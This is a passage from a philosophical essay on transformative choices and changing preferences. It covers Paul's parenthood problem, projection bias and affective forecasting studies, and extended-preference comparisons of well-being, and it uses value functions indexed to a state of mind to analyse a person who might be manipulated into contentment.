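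A good imagination might fill some of the gaps. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting, so a skilled imaginer could build up from one to the other. Randell, in *Familiar transformative experiences*, observes that if people can imagine such experiences in advance, it is unclear how the experiences could be epistemically transformative. Paul gives a similar answer to Elizabeth Harman, who suggests that raising a much younger sibling teaches a person about parenthood. Paul says that someone who had learned enough from this would already have been through the transformation. Her reply protects her definition, but it makes whether a particular couple faces her problem depend on what they have already lived through.

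Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, reformulates the decision so that a person can be uncertain about her own utilities. Instead of giving "having a child" a single value, she divides it into several outcomes according to how much parenthood might turn out to be worth to her. Suppose, with invented figures, that a childless life is worth 5 to her, and that she thinks parenthood has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 9 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 0. The expected value of having a child is then 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4, so she has the child. If the first probability were 50 per cent, the expected value would be 4.5 and she would not. Her decision changes at about 56 per cent, and most prospective parents cannot estimate the probability that precisely. Still, being uncertain about a utility is an ordinary problem, and much less serious than being unable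 to assign one at all.

Paul had considered a simpler version of this reply, in which someone who has never tasted Vegemite distinguishes two outcomes, "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". She objected that nobody can value these outcomes without knowing how intense the delight or disgust would be. But the person can distinguish intensities too, and give some probability to mild disgust and some to intense disgust.

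She has also objected that choosing this way is inauthentic, because the values come from other people's reports instead of the person's own sense of the life she is choosing. *When we really need decision theory* (2024) defends Pettigrew's method against this objection. Dougherty and colleagues think the objection confuses imagining a future from the inside with trying to satisfy one's own preferences. Authenticity may require a person to try to satisfy her own preferences, but she can do that with whatever evidence she has. This seems right to me as far as prediction goes.

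In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul proposes that people should choose partly by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Someone can know that she wants to find out without knowing whether she will enjoy what she discovers. But nearly every new experience offers a discovery. Most people would learn something from taking heroin, and they refuse it because of what they have heard about its effects. Paul can accept that, since she told Dougherty and colleagues that it can be rational to rely on testimony in cases like the Mystery Closet, and that the special problem arises where people's verdicts vary widely. But then the wish to discover can guide the choice only after testimony has ruled out the worst options, and curiosity is a weak basis for a choice that will also shape a child's life.

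Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) asked participants how they would decide whether to have children, and found that they did not give subjective value, meaning what it would be like to have them, more weight than other considerations. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, repeated the study with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. Subjective value again came fourth of six, with an average importance of 8.0 out of 10, behind talking to one's partner (9.3), the costs, and consistency with one's life goals. The researchers suspected that people give it less weight because it is hard to assess, just as a shopper who cannot judge a diamond's clarity may go by its size.

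They therefore offered participants an imaginary day in their own future as a parent, which they would remember perfectly afterwards. Seventy-six per cent said they would take it, including 96 per cent of those who leaned towards having children but were unsure and 47 per cent of those who were certain they did not want any. Of those who would take the day, 91 per cent said they would pay for it, and the median offer was $150. But the money was imaginary, and one day with a baby would teach them little about the next twenty years. The answers suggest that people want to know what parenthood is like, but someone can want better information and still be able to choose rationally without it. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague named Xie are surveying expecting parents before and after the birth to see whether the parents feel they have learned something they could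 not have learned otherwise.

### Projection bias

Even if people can estimate how another state of mind will value things, their estimates may be wrong in a regular way. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, reviewed evidence that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. Their simplest formula for this *projection bias* is

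predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state,

where α is a number from 0 to 1. If α is 0, the person predicts her future tastes perfectly, and if it is 1, she expects them to be exactly like her present ones.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her α is 0.5. After lunch, she considers buying the snack to eat when she will be hungry. She predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she refuses to pay 7 for something that will be worth 10. If she shops while hungry for a snack to eat when she will be full, she again predicts 6, and may pay 5 for something that will be worth 2.

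Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) tested this with office workers, who chose a snack that they would receive a week later. The options included apples and bananas on one side and crisps and chocolate bars on the other. Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times of day. Loewenstein and colleagues report these percentages choosing an unhealthy snack:

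| State when choosing | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

The workers knew that they would want crisps more when hungry, since the first column is higher than the second in both rows. But their hunger at the time of choosing also affected their choices. If the choices of people whose present and future states matched show what people really want in each state, hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have picked unhealthy snacks 26 per cent of the time. They did so 42 per cent of the time. Treating the percentages as valuations gives an α of (42 − 26) ÷ (78 − 26), or about 0.31. The same calculation for full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry gives about 0.42. These estimates are only rough, because even the matched groups were choosing a week ahead and nobody measured how much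 they enjoyed the snacks.

An experiment with coffee mugs gives similar figures. People who owned a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded each group for accurately predicting the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so each group's guess fell a little over halfway from its own price to the other group's actual price. These predictions were about other people, but in a separate study, people who first imagined owning a mug and then received one asked significantly more for it than they had predicted.

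Projection bias can also affect what people buy. Somebody who values a coat highly on cold days and hardly at all on warm ones will tend to overvalue it on a cold day. If she has many chances to buy and finds it harder to return a coat than to order one, she will buy too many. Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this in real orders of cold-weather clothing and equipment. They estimated that customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. That is a relative increase, so the effect is small. Cold weather may also make people think about coats without changing how much they expect to value them, and those orders might also be returned more often.

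George Loewenstein uses the term *hot-cold empathy gap* for when a calm person underestimates how strongly hunger, pain, fear or craving will affect her own behaviour. Researchers have found evidence of such gaps for states including sexual arousal, thirst and heroin craving. A stressed student may start smoking and plan to quit when she graduates because she does not appreciate how much she will want a cigarette by then.

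These results complicate Paul's picture, because the office workers had been hungry thousands of times and still misjudged what they would want. Knowing what a state is like therefore does not guarantee a good forecast of one's tastes in it. But a person who knows that she has a bias can try to correct it. If the woman with the snack knew that her α was 0.5, she could take her prediction of 6, subtract half of her present value of 2, and divide the remaining 5 by 0.5 to get the true value, 10. In practice nobody knows her own α, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn that it probably differs between states. Someone may be much better at predicting thirst than at predicting addiction.

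Over longer periods, people seem to underestimate how much they will change, even when they have no particular new state in mind. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some predicted how much their personalities, values and preferences would change in the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed in the last ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In a further study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

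Memory is a weak point here, since the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers compared their results with a survey that had tested the same people twice, about a decade apart, and the remembered changes looked roughly accurate. The concert prices are harder to interpret, because a band that was at its best ten years ago may be worse now, and a person could pay less to see it even if she had predicted her own tastes correctly.

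### Getting used to illness

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. In a study by Gilbert and colleagues (1998), assistant professors predicted how winning or losing tenure would affect their happiness, and former assistant professors who had won or lost it reported how they felt. The predicted effect was larger than the reported one. Linda Levine, Heather Lench, Robin Kaplan and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that many findings of this kind come from the wording of the questions. A person who predicts how she would feel after losing an election naturally thinks about the election, but when researchers later ask how she feels in general, she may be thinking about something else. Levine and colleagues found that people predicted their feelings *about* an event fairly well. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this, but even if Levine and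 colleagues are right, people can go wrong if they take how they will feel about an event as a guide to how they will feel most of the time.

The same problem matters more when someone is deciding about medical treatment. David Sackett and George Torrance (1978) asked people to rate life on chronic dialysis from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). People who were not patients predicted 0.39, and dialysis patients reported 0.56. Studies that follow the same people show a similar pattern. Christopher Jepson, Loewenstein and Peter Ubel (2001) asked people waiting for a kidney how they would be doing in a year. Those who received a transplant had predicted a better life than they later reported, and those who did not had predicted a worse one.

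Patients might be using the scale differently, so that 0.56 from a patient means the same as 0.39 from somebody healthy, but Loewenstein and colleagues answer that the gap grew when researchers made the scale more precise. Healthy people might also think only about the dialysis machine and forget the rest of a patient's life. But when researchers drew their attention to other parts of life, their estimates fell further below the patients' own. Asking them to think about how people adapt sometimes narrowed the gap. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, avoided some of these problems by having patients and healthy people record their moods on handheld computers over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy participants' and considerably better than healthy people expected.

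People do not adapt to everything. Some studies find that residents who expect to get used to noise become more irritated by it. This is the only case Loewenstein and colleagues mention in which people may get even the direction of change wrong. *The role of expectations in transformative experiences* (2022) argues that expectations may also affect the experience itself. A patient who dreads dialysis might then find it harder than one who expects to cope, partly because of the dread.

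Patients are mostly right about how life on dialysis feels, and everyone else is mostly wrong, since the patients are the ones who feel it. But part of their adaptation may be a change in what they want. Suppose a keen mountaineer falls ill, loses interest in mountains and becomes absorbed in chess. He may truthfully report a good life, and a healthy mountaineer who predicted despair for him was mistaken. But if the healthy mountaineer says he would hate to become someone who no longer cared about mountains, he is stating a preference rather than making a prediction.

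### What a perfect forecast would leave open

Suppose Marta could know for certain that she would rate the manipulated life 9 out of 10 every year until she died, whereas she rates her present life 6. This need not change her mind, since she had already taken her later self's contentment into account. Knowing what her later self would think of the life doesn't settle how much that opinion should count now.

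The formula for projection bias can obscure the difference between predicting later values and weighing them against present ones. Suppose the manipulated life is worth −10 by Marta's present values and +10 by her later ones. If she predicts that she will later value it at 0, she has made an error, with an α of 0.5, and her later answer in the manipulated future would show it. Now suppose she correctly predicts +10 and is asked how good that future is, all things considered. If she gives both sets of values equal weight, she again says 0. The arithmetic is the same, but no later observation could show this answer to be wrong, because it is not a prediction. Pettigrew's proposal for weighing the values of one's different selves is about this second kind of answer.

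Loewenstein and colleagues measure a person's mistakes against her "true intertemporal utility", which values what happens at each time by her tastes at that time, much as Hare's rule did. This is the right standard for snacks. A woman who has just eaten doesn't object to being hungry at four o'clock. If she will want a snack then, she wants now to have one ready, and her present lack of appetite is no reason against it. Marta, however, objects to the later state of mind.

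The amount of happiness a person predicts may matter little, as Pascal's Wager illustrates. Pascal argued that an unbeliever should try to acquire faith because the believer may gain infinite happiness. Chan (2019), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that faith might change the unbeliever so deeply that the happy believer would not be the same person in the sense that matters to self-interest. The happiness would then not benefit the person choosing. Religious conversion may not change people that much, but a weaker objection doesn't depend on whether it does. An unbeliever can accept that he would still be himself after converting, and would be blissfully happy, yet think it bad to spend eternity believing something false.

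Parenthood seems to fall between the snack and the manipulated life. Paul mentions sociological evidence that having a child can change people's preferences so that they value being parents. A woman who does not want children may therefore be right to predict that she would love her child and be glad to have had it. If she had refused only because she expected to be miserable, this prediction should make her reconsider. But if she wants to spend the next twenty years composing music, and would be sorry to become someone who no longer cared about that, she can fully believe the prediction and still decide not to have a child.

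## Ranking lives together with the minds that live them

The composer who decides against having a child is comparing two lives in which she would care about different things. In one she writes music and cares about it. In the other she raises a child, cares mostly about the child, and hardly minds that the symphony is unfinished. If she says she prefers the first life, she may mean that she wants it, or that she believes it would be better for her. A sceptic might say that she has no attitude to the pair, and that the ranking exists only in a theorist's model of her.

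Philosophers and economists mostly came to this problem while trying to compare different people, so their examples tend to involve being somebody else. Many of the same difficulties arise when a person considers how her own mind might later change, except that this change could really happen to her.

### From knowing a desire to having it

Hare thought that knowledge would do most of the work, since by Conditional Reflection a person who fully knows what she would want in a situation already shares that preference at full strength. One of his examples is a motorist who wants to move a stranger's bicycle to make room for his car. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

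1. To judge whether he ought to move the bicycle, the motorist has to imagine being the cyclist.
2. That means imagining that he has the cyclist's body, character and desires as well as the cyclist's bicycle.
3. In that situation he would mildly want the bicycle left alone, because the cyclist does.
4. To think of the imagined person as "I" is partly to take that person's side.
5. The motorist therefore has a mild preference, now, that nobody should move the bicycle if he is the cyclist.

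The main problem is in the fourth step. Hare says that calling someone "I" expresses "at least a considerably greater concern" for satisfying his preferences than for satisfying other people's. Even if that is true, one can have this greater concern without wanting exactly what the person wants, as strongly as he wants it.

The principle is most convincing for pain. If a man vividly imagines being beaten and hating it, it would be odd for him to say he doesn't mind whether it happens to him. Hare extends the principle from suffering to motivations in general, which is harder to accept when a decent person imagines being a sadist. She may well prefer not to experience the sadist's frustration, but she can still hope that somebody would stop her if she were one. Hare could reply that she hasn't imagined being the sadist fully enough, but if the only evidence for this is that she still lacks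 the sadist's desire, the reply is circular.

Rabinowicz compares the principle with a similar one about beliefs. Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who violates the belief principle is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The argument works only if she gives the hypothetical situation some chance of occurring. Rabinowicz had once suggested that a similar argument might work for preferences, but nobody has any chance of being in exactly another person's position, so it would not help Hare with the cyclist.

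Marta does have some chance of becoming the manipulated Marta. Suppose, with invented figures, that she pays £50 today to lock up her savings in case the man manipulates her, and that once he has, she pays another £50 to unlock them. She has lost £100 and her savings are unlocked again. Preferences that conflict over time can cost her money, but this doesn't show that she should adopt the later ones in advance. A couple who disagree about the thermostat can waste money in much the same way without either being irrational.

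Conditional Reflection also requires the two preferences to have the same *strength*. This makes sense only if desires in different minds can be measured on a common scale. Rabinowicz notes that Hare more or less takes such a scale for granted.

### A common scale for different minds

Economists who accept *ordinalism* hold that we can learn how well off people are only from their preferences. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains why most of them concluded that we cannot compare one person's well-being with another's. Each person's preferences rank outcomes for that person, and we cannot tell from the separate rankings how a position in one compares with a position in another.

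John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow tried to compare lives lived with different tastes and values by using *extended preferences*. An extended preference is a preference between two *extended alternatives*, each of which combines a set of living conditions with the characteristics, including the tastes and values, of someone living in them. Arrow's version counts both wine and the ability to enjoy it as goods. Harsanyi spoke of "imaginative empathy", in which you imagine having another person's position, education, tastes and values, and ask what you would then prefer.

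Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Suppose that their friend Nadia (she and her numbers are invented) ranks four packages, each of which combines being one of the diners, with that diner's tastes, and eating one of the meals. She thinks it would be best to be Makena eating meat and worst to be Laurence eating meat. We score these 1 and 0 and use gambles to score the other two. Being Laurence eating fish scores 0.6 if Nadia is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best package and a 40 per cent chance of the worst.

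| | Eating meat | Eating fish |
|---|---|---|
| Being Makena, with her tastes | 1 | 0.2 |
| Being Laurence, with his tastes | 0 | 0.6 |

Getting her favourite is worth 0.8 to Makena, and getting his is worth 0.6 to Laurence, so a whole step on Laurence's scale equals three-quarters of a step on Makena's. If the kitchen can cook only one dish for both, meat gives a total of 1 and fish gives 0.8, so someone who wants the larger total should order meat. The calculation assumes that differences in these gamble-based scores measure differences in well-being, an assumption that Amartya Sen and John Weymark have disputed.

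We could replace the two diners with two possible minds of one person. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, and the conservation job, which leaves some room for self-direction, would suit her well. Police work would probably make her value conformity even more, and Pettigrew supposes that it would then fit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job fits her present ones. This already compares satisfaction across two minds, and anyone who wants to take a weighted average of Aneri's present and later values needs a scale on which that comparison makes sense. Greaves and Lederman suggest dividing a life into "preference-slices", periods in which the person's preferences stay the same, and treating the slices as the theory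 treats different people. If we could use extended preferences to compare Makena with Laurence, we could also use them to compare Aneri's slices.

But another friend, Omar, might give 1 to being Laurence eating fish, 0.3 to being Laurence eating meat, 0.5 to being Makena eating meat and 0 to being Makena eating fish. His totals are 0.8 for meat and 1 for fish, so by his scores the diners should have fish. Unless Nadia and Omar can agree, we have two exchange rates instead of one.

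### Would everyone agree?

Harsanyi argued that fully informed people would agree. Our preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and anyone shaped by exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. In principle, psychologists could discover one formula, the same for everyone, that derives a person's preferences from their causes. Suppose that Nadia prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, while Omar prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi would say that these descriptions leave out what would cause each taste. Once we add those causes, nothing remains outside the descriptions that could make Nadia and Omar rank the lives differently.

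Broome replies that this confuses a cause of preference with an object of preference. He writes the universal formula as U(x; φ), where x is everything the person is ranking and φ is whatever has made her rank things as she does. The formula is the same for everybody, but it gives a different ranking for each value of φ. Nadia can include Omar's upbringing in the life she contemplates, but her own upbringing still shapes how she judges that life.

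Broome, using himself as an example, prefers an academic's life with an academic's character to a financial adviser's life with an adviser's character, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he would value knowledge less as an adviser, but he values it now, and he expects a real adviser to have the opposite preference. Describing the two lives in more detail gives neither Broome nor the adviser a reason to change preference.

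The same confusion can make an addiction look like a benefit. Let w₁ be the whisky a person drinks today, and let w₂ and b₂ be the whisky and bread she consumes tomorrow. Drinking today makes her care more about whisky tomorrow, so we could represent tomorrow's preferences by

U = w₁w₂ + b₂.

Suppose she will have 3 units of whisky and 4 of bread tomorrow. U is 7 if she drinks 1 unit of whisky today and 10 if she drinks 2, but this rise doesn't show that the extra drink does her good. Dividing the formula by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which ranks tomorrow's options in exactly the same order but falls from 7 to 5 with the extra drink. Tomorrow she may have no preference about what she drank today, so neither the rise nor the fall means anything. According to Broome, Menahem Yaari made the mistake of treating such a change as meaningful in a 1978 model of addiction, and took care to avoid it in later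 work.

Someone might try to get round the problem by judging each life with the mind that it produces. Broome has an example that tests this. Suppose that comfort is addictive, so that the more of it you have, the more you prefer it to excitement. A person with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement would rather stay there than have 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. In the second life she would prefer the second. Broome gives two formulas that represent these preferences, and their causes, equally well. With natural logarithms, they give these scores when each life's own mind does the judging:

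| Life | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60 comfort, 40 excitement | 3.93 | 6.55 |
| 40 comfort, 60 excitement | 3.93 | 9.83 |

The lives tie under the first formula, and the exciting one is well ahead under the second, although nothing about the person differs between the columns. So we cannot tell from the two minds' preferences which life is better for her. Likewise, Marta prefers her present life now and would prefer the manipulated life later, but we cannot tell from this which life is better, or by how much.

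Broome finds another argument for agreement mixed in with Harsanyi's causal one. If Nadia took on *all* of Laurence's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would remain. Living as Laurence would then be as good for her as Laurence's life is for Laurence, and the same holds for Omar. If people prefer what is better for them, Nadia and Omar should rank these lives alike.

Broome accepts this up to the last step. Nadia's preference for one stranger's life can hardly make that life better for the stranger, so it could at most reflect some independent fact about which life is better. He also doubts that such a fact always exists. An academic and a financial adviser can weigh knowledge and luxury differently even if both are rational and well informed. This seems right for careers, but less obviously right when one of the lives is full of pain. Broome himself is sure that some lives are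 objectively better than others. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) concludes that ordinalism cannot allow comparisons between people, and he takes this as a reason to reject ordinalism.

### Sympathy instead of empathy

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) tries to keep extended preferences while dropping Harsanyi's claim that everyone shares them. He also objects to Harsanyi's use of empathy. Some people have attributes that the person imagining them could not acquire without ceasing to be who she is, so she cannot imagine being them. She might also prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to how well it goes for the person living it. For example, someone might refuse on moral grounds to be a rich slave trader, but this would not show that the slave trader was badly off.

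Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, by which he means care and concern for the other person. A sympathetic spectator considers what she would want for Laurence if she cared about him, rather than whether she would like to be him. She also relies on her judgements about well-being. Spectators may rank lives differently, and Adler derives his comparisons from all their rankings together. His ranking can also leave some pairs of lives unranked.

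The worry about impossible attributes is less serious for a person's own future, since on most views Marta would still be Marta after the manipulation. The worry about irrelevant reasons is more serious. She may hate that future partly because the man gets away with it, which has little bearing on how well her life would go. Asking what she would want out of concern for the later Marta helps filter out such reasons.

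We cannot tell which of Marta's minds defines what is good for her just by sympathizing with her. One friend who cares about her may hope that she gets away from the man even if she would be less content, while another may hope that nobody disturbs her contentment.

### Preferring to be someone else

Greaves and Lederman defend the idea that extended preferences are ordinary preferences. It makes little sense for Makena to prefer that Makena be identical to Laurence, because she knows they are two people. But in a case David Lewis discusses, a madman called Heimson can believe that *he himself* is David Hume without believing that Heimson is Hume. If beliefs can be first-personal like this, preferences can be too.

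One way to model this is with a *centred world*, a pair consisting of a possible world and a person in it. Makena prefers the pair in which she is Makena, eating meat, to the pair in which she is Laurence, eating fish. Greaves and Lederman leave out times for simplicity but note that a full version would need them. Representing Marta's preference about being herself next year requires adding a time. Makena can prefer one pair to the other even though she knows she will never be Laurence, just as someone who is ill can prefer to be well even if she knows she won't recover.

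They then argue that extended preferences exist but cannot serve the purpose for which Harsanyi used them. Suppose Olga, who values intellectual achievement, prefers one possible life, O1, to another, O2, while Neil, who values high earnings, prefers N1 to N2. Suppose also that everyone, including Olga and Neil, would rather live O2 as Olga than N1 as Neil, and would rather live N2 as Neil than O1 as Olga. If people are better off with what they prefer for themselves, O1 is better than O2, and N1 is better than N2. If we also respect unanimous preferences, O2 is better than N1, and N2 is better than O1. These rankings form a circle, with O1 above O2, O2 above N1, N1 above N2, and N2 above O1.

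Olga and Neil can each have a consistent ranking. Olga's is N2, O1, O2, N1, and Neil's is O2, N1, N2, O1. The circle arises because Olga ranks Neil's two lives in the opposite order from Neil, and Neil does the same with Olga's. The *Principle of Acceptance* would forbid this, because it requires everyone to adopt Neil's ranking when comparing lives they would live as Neil. It closely resembles Conditional Reflection, but it concerns the order of preferences, not their strength.

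Greaves and Lederman think the principle is false on an ordinary understanding of rationality. Olga may think so little of a banker's desires that she now wants them to be frustrated if she ever comes to have them. She would rather be an academic who longs to be a banker than a banker who is glad to be one. She need not be confused, and a banker's desires are hardly repugnant, so the exception to Hare's principle covers much more than sadists.

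A theorist who wants to base comparisons between people on extended preferences then has three options, and Greaves and Lederman find all of them unattractive:

- Give up the Principle of Acceptance. The theory will then sometimes contradict what rational people prefer for their own lives, although respecting those preferences was its original purpose.
- Require rational people to follow the facts about which lives are better, but let them differ where there is no such fact. Two lives are then comparable only if nobody has the opposite strict preference. One rational person who regards education as a curse would be enough to stop us from saying that more of it makes anyone better off.
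- Require complete agreement. What Robert would ideally prefer then depends on what Sarah would ideally prefer, even if he has no concern for her. The theory also goes in a circle, because it explains better lives by rational preferences and rational preferences by better lives.

If people's extended preferences differ, the theorist also needs a rule for combining them. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman show that any such rule faces a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. By that theorem, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. They recommend giving up the condition that the combined ranking of two lives should depend only on how people rank those two.

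Greaves and Lederman mention two other ways to compare minds. The first uses the structure of each ranking, so that two people are equally well off if each has, say, her third-worst outcome. This seems to miss how much people care. If a drug left someone with a single preference, a mild one for tea over coffee, she would be at the top of her scale whenever she got tea. The second treats strength of desire as a basic fact we can compare directly, as we do when we say that one child wants an ice cream more than another does. This fits ordinary speech better, but they say hardly anyone has worked it out.

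### When the ranking changes too

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, applies extended preferences to one person whose values may change. He distinguishes them from *limited* preferences, which compare situations while the person's tastes stay fixed. Two gourmands may like all the same dishes equally, so that their limited preferences about food are the same, while one of them would gladly swap his palate for a love of music and the other would not. Voorhoeve thinks that a measure of welfare should include this difference. Being committed to art, for example, involves wanting to go on appreciating it, and someone who was indifferent to which values he had would lack such commitments. (This is close to Frankfurt's point about wanting to want something.)

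His main example is an artist who could go to business school and become a banker with a banker's values. On the artist's present scale, being a successful artist who loves art scores 1, and being a struggling artist with a banker's values scores 0. Being a struggling artist who loves art scores 0.8, because the artist is indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. Being a successful banker with a banker's values scores only 0.3, but after the change he would score that same life 1, as the best possible.

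Voorhoeve sees no good way to choose between 0.3 and 1. If we use the later score, we ignore the artist's present interest in what he becomes, but if we use the present score, we judge a contented banker for the rest of his life by values he no longer has. Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a measure of welfare that isn't based on preferences, and suggests a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable.

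Broome's warning about formulas applies to averaging the two scores for the banker's life to get 0.65. The scores come from different rankings, and we don't yet know how much of one equals how much of the other. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 only because Voorhoeve set it up that way, and a score of 1 means that a life is best according to the mind doing the ranking. A list of shared goods might supply a common measure, although the artist and the banker could well disagree about how much each item should count.

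### Desire, belief or construction

If the composer's preference is a desire, as Greaves and Lederman's account suggests, it belongs to her present standpoint. The mother she might become could have the opposite desire, and neither would be mistaken. More information could change what the composer wants, but once she has that information, her desire doesn't have to match any further fact. On this reading, Marta can reject the manipulated life while knowing exactly how content she would be in it, and her later self can accept it just as sincerely.

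The composer may instead be expressing a belief about which life is better for her. Greaves and Lederman say this is in effect how Adler understands comparisons between different people. They object that such beliefs cannot rescue a theory that bases well-being on preferences. A life plausibly needs more than somebody's good opinion to be good, even if being cool may consist only in people thinking you are cool. The objection does not apply to theories that base well-being on something other than preferences.

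Considered as beliefs, Marta's present and later verdicts contradict each other, and if there is a fact about which life is better, one of them is wrong. In that case, she should treat her later opinion as testimony. The later Marta knows what the life is like, but the man has controlled what she hears about the alternatives.

The sceptic thinks the theorist constructs the preference. That reading fits the formulas for comfort and excitement, whose combined scores represent nobody's ranking. It may also fit a proposal by Voorhoeve that Greaves and Lederman discuss. He imagines someone with such severe amnesia that she does not know who she is, and asks whether she would rather learn that she is Makena, about to eat meat, or Laurence, about to eat fish. We could ask an amnesiac Marta whether she hopes to find that she is free or that she is manipulated and happy. Her answer would depend on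 which values she still had, and the theorist decides which ones the amnesia spares. Rabinowicz says of a similar device, in which people pretend not to know whose position they occupy, "pretence in, pretence out". A constructed ranking can still be useful for calculation, but Marta has no reason to defer to it unless she accepts the choices that went into it.

Marta can partly test whether her objection rests on a desire or a belief by imagining that she became convinced the manipulated life would be better for her. If her objection would then disappear, it rests on a belief about her own good. If she would still want to keep her present mind, she has a desire that doesn't depend on that belief, and she can't offer that desire as proof that the manipulated life would be bad for her.

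## Value functions tied to a state of mind

Marta's objection to the manipulated life is hard to express in decision theorists' usual notation. An ordinary value function V gives each outcome one number, so V(life with her friends) might be 4. But Marta would rate the manipulated life very differently today than after a year of living it, so V(manipulated life) could be either of two numbers.

We can fix this by writing V_θ(outcome) for the value of an outcome as judged from the state of mind θ. V_clear then gives Marta's judgements today, and V_manipulated gives those she would make once the man had changed her. She objects partly to the mind she would have in the outcome, so we include that too and write V_θ(outcome, m), where m is the mind being evaluated.

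The extra term also helps with harmless changes of taste. Suppose a coffee drinker expects to stop liking coffee and start liking tea. He now gives coffee a 6 and tea a 1, which makes the change look like a loss. But he doesn't mind which drink he likes, as long as he gets it. He would give tea a 6 when the drinker loves tea and a 1 when the drinker loves coffee. His later self would give the same scores, so the two agree.

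Marta's two selves do disagree. Suppose they rate the two lives, each taken together with the mind she would have in it, as follows:

| Standpoint | Clear-minded life | Happily manipulated life |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-minded Marta | 4 | −5 |
| Manipulated Marta | 1 | 9 |

Someone who judges each life by the mind Marta would have in it compares 4 with 9 and favours manipulation. If clear-minded Marta judges both lives, she compares 4 with −5 and rejects manipulation. If manipulated Marta judges both, she compares 1 with 9 and accepts it. Judging each life by its own mind ignores the −5 and the 1, the only values that each Marta assigns to having the other mind, though it looks impartial because each Marta judges the life she would be living. It also requires a common scale for the two Martas, because the 4 and the 9 come from different functions. Comparing 4 with −5 requires no common scale,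 since both values come from clear-minded Marta's function.

### State-dependent utility

Economists have a related idea, *state-dependent utility*, in which the value of a thing depends on the state of the world when a person gets it. For example, an umbrella is worth more when it rains. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes a simple version with two possible states. The person has a belief about how likely each state is and a utility function for each state, and she chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If the two functions are the same, her utility is state-independent.

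An economist cannot work out both a person's beliefs and her utilities from her choices alone. Suppose a woman is indifferent between receiving £100 if she falls ill and receiving £100 if she stays well. She may think illness has a 50 per cent chance and value money equally in both cases. Or she may think it has a 20 per cent chance and value money four times as much when ill, which would also make her indifferent, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Both explanations fit every bet she would accept, so the economist needs other evidence about her beliefs.

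*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) argues that once an economist knows what a person actually believes, the economist can define the person's "actual" utility function and say what it means for her to prefer one state to another. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) separates the utility of getting something in a state from the utility of the state itself. If her choices also fit a model with state-independent utility, the utility of the state itself is the probability in that model divided by the probability she really believes. In the example, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for illness and 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for health. The larger number here reflects how much more a pound matters to her when she is ill, not a wish to be ill.

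A state in such a model could be "I have been manipulated". But the model has only one chooser, who ranks her options before she knows which state will occur. Strictly, her utility for the manipulated state is the value she now gives to an outcome in that state, which for Marta would be −5. This is easily confused with the value she would give it once she was in that state, which would be 9. The notation u(outcome, state) fits both readings because it has only one place for a state of mind, and describing Marta's problem requires two.

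### A decision process in which the person changes

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of making decisions in steps. At each step, the world is in some state and an agent picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward function assigns a number to the move. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The model has a single reward function, which stays the same whatever happens.

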